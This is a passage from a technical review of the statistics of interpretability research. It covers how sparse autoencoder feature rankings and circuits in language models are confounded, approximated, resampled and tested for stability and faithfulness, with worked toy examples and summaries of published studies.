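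The result is still strong evidence against naming a feature after a contrast between two sources of text. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen this way. Information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or one feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour cues. Suppose a reasoning activation is the sum of a fixed cue direction with coefficient 1 and a part of equal length that varies from text to text and is spread over 400 other directions. A typical coefficient in the varied part is then 0.05. Suppose also that the SAE uses a common sparsity penalty, which shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount, here 0.1, and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a coefficient of 0.9, while only about 1% of the varied part's squared length survives. This model assumes perpendicular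 directions and a fixed dictionary, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove that real SAEs work this way.

A small steering test adds little evidence. Steering Gemma-3-12B along each of its top three features, at twice the feature's maximum activation, lowered accuracy on the science test GPQA from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the lowest result probably reflects broken output. Steering with random vectors of the same length might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

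### Features that fire often or are very large

Confounds come from the texts, but the scoring method can also rank the wrong features too high. For example, averaging a feature's activation and slope separately and then multiplying the averages favours features that are always on. Suppose a rare feature has an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred, and both are zero on the rest. The average of the products is 0.05, but the product of the averages is 0.0005. Guo and colleagues identify the covariance between the size of an edit and the model's sensitivity as a source of error, and name the ablation of rarely firing features as the typical case. Multiplying on each prompt before averaging avoids the problem.

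Very large activations cause another artifact. In many language models, a few entries in the activation vector become extremely large on certain tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs often reconstructed this direction by adding dozens of features that each point only partly along it, with their other components cancelling out.

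For example, suppose the first coordinate is the dominant direction, and two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If both have an activation of 100, they add up to (120, 0). Ablating the first feature leaves (60, −80). This creates a large error in the second coordinate, where the model's activation was zero, and the resulting damage makes the feature look important.

These features made up about 1% of each dictionary's active features, but their share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times as large. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature orthogonal to the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, which fits the explanation that ablation breaks a cancellation.

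Researchers can expose the artifact by excluding features partly aligned with the dominant direction and ranking the rest again, or by training the SAE on activations with that direction removed. Matched random features are a weaker control, because a feature matched on size and firing rate may also be partly aligned with the dominant direction. Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

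### Concepts split over several features

An important concept can also rank too low because the SAE divides it among features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In feature splitting, several features replace one, each active on its own share of the texts. If a feature with an average score of 0.60 splits evenly into six, each scores 0.10 and may be left off the list. In absorption, a specific feature is active instead of a general one wherever both apply. A general deception feature might then be inactive on financial fraud, because a fraud feature already includes the deception direction, and ablating the general feature would change nothing on those prompts.

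When several features carry the same signal, ablating any one of them can have no effect, as with the two copied inputs in the earlier example, even though patching in any one of them changes the behaviour. Suppose three features each add 2 to a sum, and the model refuses a request if the sum exceeds 1. Patching any one of them into a prompt that lacks all three causes a refusal, but ablating any one when all three are present leaves a sum of 4, so the model still refuses. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised model.

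*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it. The study therefore relies on steering, which adds a signal and so works even when other features carry the same signal.

Joint ablation is a better test of how much the features contribute on ordinary prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated whole sets of selected features at the last token of the prompt, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back each time so that it couldn't account for the result. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points. The study compared each drop with the effect of ablating 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity, and concluded that the selected sets contributed more. A joint ablation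 can still miss something that carries the concept but wasn't selected, so a null result doesn't rule out that the concept contributes.

### Interventions that leave the normal range

An ablation shows how the model normally works only if the altered activations resemble ones the model produces by itself, and removing many features at once makes this less likely. Zero is a normal value for a feature that is usually off, but it may never occur for one that is always on. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on the replacement value, which papers often don't state.

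Values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural, but patching the second coordinate of (0, *r*) into (*r*, 0) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, 1.41*r* from the centre. The paper also measures shifts away from the natural distribution for three common intervention methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions.

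Such a shift does not undermine most claims if it has no effect on later layers, but it can switch on a pathway that the model never uses on real text. The intervention can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

One control is to flag activations that lie far from the normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its normal variation, and flags anything above 2. Unless the library rescales this distance, that threshold is much too low, because ordinary normally distributed activations in 100 dimensions lie at a distance of about 10. The library then treats a flagged activation as harmful if its effect is large, but a real cause would also have a large effect.

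Distance from natural activations is an unreliable guide to whether an intervention succeeded through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Liu and Chen then tested how well various measures identified these interventions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a task about gendered pronouns, worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance did well in some settings and badly in others.

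Their own test reruns the model with the intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the decision disappears, the decision depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when only the combination of neurons was abnormal.

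In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when an optimised search had to avoid the most obvious directions. These experiments patched activations or moved them along learned directions, so the rates may not carry over to ablating SAE features. The results still suggest that this risk is greatest when an optimiser searches for an intervention that works.

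### Saturated gradients

Gradients avoid this problem because they describe only very small changes, but for the same reason they can miss a large effect. In the earlier example of a feature eight units above its average, attribution predicted that ablation would change the loss by 0.008, but the actual change was 1.38. Integrated gradients would have detected this effect. The slopes at four evenly spaced points between the original activation and the ablated one are 0.003, 0.020, 0.129 and 0.523. Multiplying their average, 0.169, by the distance of 8 gives an estimated change of 1.35.

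*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a ReLU unit has a gradient of exactly zero when it is inactive. If removing a feature would switch the unit on, gradient-based attribution gives the feature no score for that effect. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that, in small transformers, attribution was negatively correlated with measured patching effects once training had converged. Some circuit studies therefore use integrated gradients from the start, including *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which looks for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence.

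Zhang and Wang instead correct the score with the second-order term of the approximation, which takes one more backward pass per component. In the invented example, that would raise the estimate only from 0.008 to 0.040, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point too. In their experiments, a single correction cut the average error for the five most important attention heads from 20% to 8% on one Llama-3.1-8B task, but raised it from 22% to 47% on a Pythia-410M task where the changes were large. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the errors to 4% and 18%, respectively.

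Saturation may matter less for single SAE features than for whole attention heads. Zhang and Wang also scored about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, and the uncorrected estimates correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the exact effects. Guo and colleagues found much weaker correlations for the Gemma models, so this close agreement doesn't hold everywhere.

Measuring a component exactly shows the error in its estimate, and a few such measurements can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They measured a representative sample exactly, added its median error to every unmeasured estimate, and used the remaining running time to check the highest scores. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time only to check the highest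 scores. But a shared correction can't reorder the components it is applied to, so features that the gradient misses altogether still need a direct check.

### Features that enter after an intervention

Attribution graphs add one more approximation. They predict how changing a feature in one layer alters the features in a later layer, usually with the set of active features held fixed. But many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, and an intervention can change which features are kept.

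Suppose *k* is 2 and three features in the later layer score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Ablating an earlier feature lowers the second feature's score by 0.2, to 2.8. The third feature now enters the top two with an activation of 2.9, and the second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to zero. A graph with a fixed feature set predicts only that the second feature falls to 2.8, and leaves out the third.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that ablating one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. In those cases, features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Weaker interventions had less effect. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

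Li's remedy is to predict the new scores of *all* features and apply the selection rule again:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big),$$

where *p* contains the scores before the intervention and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ their predicted change. On a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1, this reduced the median error for one pair of SAEs from 0.739 to 0.121. The advantage disappeared when Li ablated all 16 active features at once (0.670, against 0.631 for the fixed set).

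Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in the output with the true change. The average error was 0.285 with reselection, 0.146 with the fixed set, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

The swap is partly an artifact of the SAE. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction jumps even if the model's activation has hardly moved, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error offsets the jump. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so nothing offset the jump. A feature that enters after an ablation is therefore not necessarily a step in the model's computation.

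This problem depends heavily on the type of SAE. With a ReLU SAE, the activation of a feature that crosses the threshold starts from zero and does not jump. Features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change with the ReLU SAE, and the fixed graph's error was just 0.075. Attribution scores for the output, such as those of Dupre la Tour and Mossing, don't pass through a second SAE, so this problem doesn't affect them.

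For a shortlist, the best control is to rerun the model after each ablation and recompute the later features. This is exact, and on a data-centre GPU it was also faster than Li's prediction. Rerunning took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions, and Li's prediction took 10.3.

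## Whether the same features return on other prompts and in other dictionaries

Rerunning the model gives an exact effect for each feature on a shortlist, but the shortlist depends on which prompts the researchers used and which SAE they trained. Researchers can measure how much the shortlist changes by repeating the selection many times with other prompts and SAEs.

### Resampling the prompts

The usual way to do this is the bootstrap:

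1. Draw prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and about 37% will be missing. Draw all rewordings of one question together.
2. Repeat the whole selection on the new sample and keep the top-k list.
3. Do this at least 100 times.
4. Record each feature's inclusion rate, which is the share of lists that contain it.
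5. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of lists, and average the results.

For paired attribution scores, this takes no new model runs, because each resample only averages the stored scores again.

If two lists of *k* features share *s* of them, the Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}.$$

Two lists of 100 that share half their features therefore have an index of 0.33, and an index of 0.8 requires 89 shared features. Two random lists from a dictionary of *m* features share *k*²/*m* on average, which gives a chance level of about

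$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2m - k}.$$

Two random lists of 100 from 30,000 features have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.002, so almost any real ranking will exceed it. An index well above chance shows that the lists have something in common, but most of each list can still be noise.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen bootstrapped their ranking of 32,000 features in Qwen3-1.7B 500 times and recorded which features reached the top 50. The leading 12 features reached it every time, and the top-ranked feature stayed at rank 1 or 2 in at least 95% of the resamples. But they resampled completions rather than prompts, so nearly every resample contained all 40 prompts. The result shows that the ranking doesn't depend on which completions the model happened to give, but it is much weaker evidence that the same features would rank highly on other prompts.

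A more general weakness of bootstrap inclusion rates is that every resample comes from the same original data. A useless feature that scored high by chance on the original prompts therefore tends to score high in the resamples too. In the invented example with 30,000 features and 35 prompt pairs, a useless feature with a score of 4.1 would appear on about 58% of the bootstrapped top-100 lists, but on only about one in 400 lists made from fresh sets of 35 pairs. Two bootstrapped lists would share about 13 features, 7 of them useless, while two lists from separate sets of prompts would share about 16, nearly all relevant.

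### Stability selection

A high enough inclusion rate can still rule out most useless features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, derived a bound on how many get through. Their method repeatedly draws a random half of the data without replacement, selects features on each half, and keeps every feature whose inclusion rate reaches a threshold π above one half. If each selection keeps *k* of *m* features, the expected number *V* of useless features in the final set satisfies

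$$E[V] \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{k^2}{m}.$$

For 100 picks per resample out of 30,000 features and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 1.25 × 0.33, or about 0.4.

If the halves come in pairs, each split of the prompts produces two lists, and a feature on 90% of all lists must be on both lists for at least 80% of the splits. The two halves share no prompts, so a useless feature that appears on one list in 300 appears on both lists of a given split with a probability of 1 in 90,000. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it does so for at least 80% of the splits is at most 1/90,000 divided by 0.8. Among 30,000 such features, the expected number that do so is therefore at most about 0.4.

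The bound rests on two assumptions besides independent prompts. The first is that the selection is no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. The second is that the useless features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities of selection, so each has the same chance of making a list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, but they report that the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

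SAE features are unlikely to be exchangeable, because some are noisier than others and many never fire on the prompts. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 features are active on the prompts and the rest always score zero, all the useless picks come from those 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.4 to 4.2. Researchers should therefore count only the features that had a real chance of being selected.

When the assumptions hold, the bound is conservative. In the invented example, a 90% threshold would keep, on average, fewer than one of the 50 relevant features and almost no useless ones. A 60% threshold would keep about 6 relevant features and 0.5 useless ones, compared with a bound of 1.7 useless ones. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% gave a similar result, keeping 7 relevant features and 0.8 useless ones.

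Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, using measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin production in each sample. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to the vitamin. A standard regression method, tuned for the best predictions, included 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by inclusion rate instead, the top four were unshuffled. In a variant that also randomised the penalty on each gene, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. They found that 100 subsamples were enough, and that thresholds between 60% and 90% gave similar results.

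Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the exchangeability assumption by using both halves of each split. Their bound holds for any number of splits, but it limits how many features are kept despite a low chance of selection, rather than how many useless features are kept. In the example with 100 picks, it allows an average of at most 0.4 kept features whose chance of making a list from half the prompts is 1 in 300 or less. With 50 splits and a mild assumption about the shape of a distribution, this falls to 0.14. The bound doesn't cover a noisy useless feature with a 30% chance of selection, or a feature for answer length that makes every list.

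### How much circuits change between samples

The broadest measurements of this kind cover circuit edges, the connections between model components, rather than SAE features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three standard tasks: naming the person who receives an object, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

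They first measured how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. For GPT-2 small, they computed exact effects by patching each edge separately, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For scores from attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean, so the gradient approximation adds considerable variation. The exact measurements take too much compute to repeat on the larger models.

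Averages can still be useful with variation of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. The relevant features in the invented example are noisier, with a standard deviation of twice the mean. Small errors in the scores can still produce large differences between circuits, because a circuit has a sharp cutoff and an edge just above it in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

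Méloux and colleagues used a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, and repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, on new datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The averages over models and tasks were as follows.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Circuit error |
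|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If the circuits were the same size, an index of 0.56 would mean that two of them share about 72% of their edges. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. For GPT-2 small, the indices sometimes fell into separate clusters. This could mean that several distinct circuits fit the data, or that a few borderline edges appear in some circuits but not others.

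Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because new datasets have sampling noise too. Two new datasets should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. This counts against Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. Some other difference between the tests, such as the number of prompts, may explain part of the gap. The rows also cover different tasks, because the study did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

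The choice of settings sometimes mattered even more. On the instruction-tuned Llama, changing the scoring method or the way of averaging lowered the overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.07 on one task and 0.09 on another. These circuits were tiny, though. The 0.07 comes from two circuits, one with nine edges and one with six, that share one edge.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A fixed threshold is hard to apply to top-*k* lists because the index depends on where the list ends. Suppose the researchers in the invented example had 148 prompt pairs. Across separate sets of prompts, nearly all 50 relevant features would make every top 100, but different noise features would fill the other 50 places, giving an index of 0.33. A top 50 from the same data would score about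 0.93. Computing the index for several values of *k* can therefore help researchers decide where to cut the list.

### Separating templates

Some of the variation between samples comes from mixing prompts that the model handles in different ways. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of prompts from two templates. The model relies on feature A for the first template and feature B for the second, and each feature scores 0.6 on its own template and zero on the other. In a random sample of 35 prompts, the top-ranked feature is the one whose template has at least 18 prompts. Two such samples will have different top features about half the time, even though both features are real and their scores have no noise. Ranking the features separately for each template gives the same top feature for that template in every sample.

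Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found something similar in real models. They computed a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also differed by template on the paper's other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

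Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They derived their circuits from averages over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues used single prompts, and a paraphrase may change a prompt less than a new template does. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since nobody can list all the templates.

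They also reduced the variation between samples from a single template by changing the score. Integrated gradients multiply an activation's total change by its average slope. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change during each step by the slope at that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in a step where the slope is 1 and by 1 in a step where the slope is 0. Integrated gradients give 10 × 0.5 = 5, while CEAP gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9, the actual effect.

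Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits within each template. Across four models, the Jaccard index was higher with CEAP than with integrated gradients, or about the same. Some of what looks like sampling noise therefore comes from the score, and can be reduced by changing the score as well as by collecting more prompts.

### Certified lists

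Another approach is to leave out unstable components. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from a dataset with a fixed probability, run the circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes only the components that appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs. The method rejects components that are absent from more than a fraction τ of the runs and makes no decision about the rest, which are also left out.

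This resembles stability selection but comes with a different guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, each decision would stay the same after any *r* additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, which Anani and colleagues used for image models, *r* is 1. To guarantee stability under five edits, researchers would have to delete about 90% of the examples in each run. That leaves three or four of 35 prompts, far too few for a ranking.

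On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. In an image model, the ordinary circuit for digital watches included neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and the certified circuit left them out. With intermediate results stored, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one.

The theorem from Anani and colleagues covers only small edits to the dataset that the researchers already have, so it doesn't establish their claim that the circuits provably reflect the concept rather than artifacts of the dataset. The neurons for hands and wrists dropped out because they were in the circuit in some runs and not in others. If every photograph had shown a watch on a wrist, the wrist neurons could have stayed in as easily as those for watch faces.

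### A shared core across prompts

Circuits that differ from prompt to prompt may still have some features in common. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contribute to the scores of linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Their features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the output of part of a layer from that part's input. They built an attribution graph for each of 100 prompts per concept. Much of each graph was specific to its prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

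Part of this lead is built in, because a feature that appears in only a few graphs can hardly predict the score across all prompts. A fairer comparison would select the predictive features on one set of prompts and count their appearances on another. Even so, the result suggests that some features can recur consistently even when the average Jaccard index is low. If any two lists of 100 features share the same 20 and no others, the index is only 0.11, but those 20 have an inclusion rate of 100%. Reporting inclusion rates along with the index would show which features recur.

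### Retraining the SAE

All these tests keep the dictionary fixed. SAE training starts from random values, so a second SAE trained on the same activations will have a different set of features, which may not include the top pick. The same feature number refers to unrelated features in different dictionaries, so researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, usually with a threshold of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It pairs features one to one and accepts a pair only if the encoder weights and the feature directions both give that pairing, each with a similarity above 0.7.

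Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a matching feature, meaning one with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but few features were near that. Most had a match in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

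Because of this split, a few extra SAEs are enough to classify most features. A feature that returns in at least 95% of SAEs has at least an 86% chance of appearing in all three new SAEs, while one that returns in at most 5% has at most a 14% chance of appearing in any of them.

The unstable features were also less important on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, then sets of unstable ones four times as large to make up for the lower firing rate. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions. However, features for rare behaviours also fire rarely, so their importance to those behaviours may not show up in an average over all text.

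An unstable feature need not be noise. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional part of the activation space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while a second uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The highest similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature has a match, yet both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of different SAEs lay in similar subspaces. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did about as well on another. If a top pick has no match in a second SAE, researchers can check whether its direction lies in the span of a few of the second SAE's features, and ablate those features as a set.

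Whether features return in another dictionary also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features in Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference under the strict rule, for two types of SAE.

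| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

With 5 million tokens, the small SAEs already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, so an SAE's reconstruction quality is no evidence that another SAE would contain the same features. Even when the one-to-one matching paired two features, their meanings could differ. In one pair with moderate similarity, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code.

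These shares are much lower than the 75% for GPT-2, but the model, the SAEs and the matching rule all differ. The study compares each small SAE with one reference, so it doesn't show how closely two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. If so, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less.

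### Stable artifacts and unstable mechanisms

A feature that appears on every list can still have the wrong label. When Ma and colleagues repeated their search for reasoning features with two other ranking scores, the top-100 lists overlapped substantially, but they again confirmed none of the features as reasoning features. All three scores compared the same two groups of texts, so they favored features that respond to the same cues.

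The shared core that Palit and colleagues describe contains similar cases. Their most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs, but it fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews. They think it detects that the text is a review. One reasoning feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts. It responds to questions that offer a choice, such as "formal or casual".

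Steering can reveal such a mistake when resampling can't. One of the top 50 features in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's bootstrapped ranking seemed to stand for disclaimers about being an AI. If that label were right, adding the feature's direction should have produced more disclaimers. But the share of answers to questions about the model's identity that contained a disclaimer fell from 87.5% without steering to zero at a strength of +1,000. At +500, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

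Conversely, a feature that drops off the list may still have a real effect. In the invented example with 35 prompt pairs, 8.6 of the top 10 features are relevant on average. But there are 50 relevant features and only ten places, so two top 10s from separate sets of prompts share only 1.5 features on average, for an index of 0.08. A longer list or more prompts would show that the missing features have real effects too.

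Near-copies cause a similar problem. If six fraud features have almost the same direction and exactly one of them appears on each list, each may appear on only a sixth of the lists. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest recording how often *at least one* member of a related group appears, which in this example would be 100% of the time.

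## Testing a circuit built from selected features

A circuit is a claim about a whole set of parts and the connections between them, so it is easier to get wrong than a claim about one feature. Suppose a circuit has 20 parts, and each has an independent 10% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

and on average two are false. If 30 connections between the parts carry the same risk, the chance that everything is right falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To be 90% sure of the 20 parts alone, researchers would need an error rate of about 0.5% per part.

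The risk of missing a real part of the circuit also grows with the number of parts. A search with an 80% chance of finding each of 20 real parts finds all of them only 1.2% of the time.

Real errors are seldom independent. If the 20 features are near-copies that are right or wrong together, the whole set could be right as much as 90% of the time. But we usually don't know how the errors are related. So a false discovery rate of 10% is enough to claim that most of these features matter, while claiming that they *are* the circuit requires a limit on the familywise error rate.

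### Choices that change the circuit

Most published tests examine circuits built from attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main kinds of component in a layer, rather than from SAE features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges between components in GPT-2 small.

To run a circuit on its own, researchers must replace the values on the edges outside it with zeros, average values, or values from another prompt. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of search methods.

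Some evaluations keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the looser rule raised accuracy for the same selected edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

A filter meant to remove useless edges can also let most of them through. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one that keeps an edge if its average score has a consistent sign across τ bootstrap samples. The filter computes a confidence interval by dividing the spread of the bootstrap averages by √τ. But that spread is already the standard error, so drawing more bootstrap samples can make the interval arbitrarily narrow. With 100 bootstrap samples and a cutoff at zero, about 84% of useless edges would pass instead of 5%.

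### Five hypothesis tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed five tests and applied them to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. The indirect-object circuit names the person who receives an object, and the greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year. The other two are in much smaller models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

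| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the circuit must | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | retain the null | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | retain the null | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | retain the null for every edge | Induction, possibly docstring |
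| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | reject the null | All four |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | reject the null | All four, or all but docstring |

The first three tests are strict, and two circuits that researchers had built into a model passed all three. The equivalence test counts how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails as badly as a useless one. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%.

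Retaining a null hypothesis is weak evidence for it, because a test with too little data can also fail to reject it. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.67, but its dataset has only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real violation. They also contradict themselves on the docstring circuit, calling it minimal in the main results but reporting in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges stand out from irrelevant ones.

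For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues need irrelevant edges. They add a random input-to-output path to the circuit, assume that the path is irrelevant, and measure the effect of removing one of the edges it added. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges in the circuit.

The last two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. Shi and colleagues also build these from random paths, adding paths until each circuit reaches a chosen size. To pass the sufficiency test at the 5% level, a circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit that large can easily lack an edge the task needs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random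 circuit keeps each one independently with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 20 only 12% of the time.

The result of the partial necessity test depends on where the random circuits come from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing every edge in the model did less damage than removing only the circuit when the replacement values came from another prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

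### Fairer random circuits

Later studies often use the sufficiency test or something like it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) repeated the random sampling ten times. If each repetition draws one circuit, beating all ten gives a p-value of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, when testing whether the circuit beats more than 90% of random circuits. That result would show with 95% confidence only that the circuit beats at least about 74% of them.

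Researchers also have to measure the score of a random circuit rather than assume it is zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

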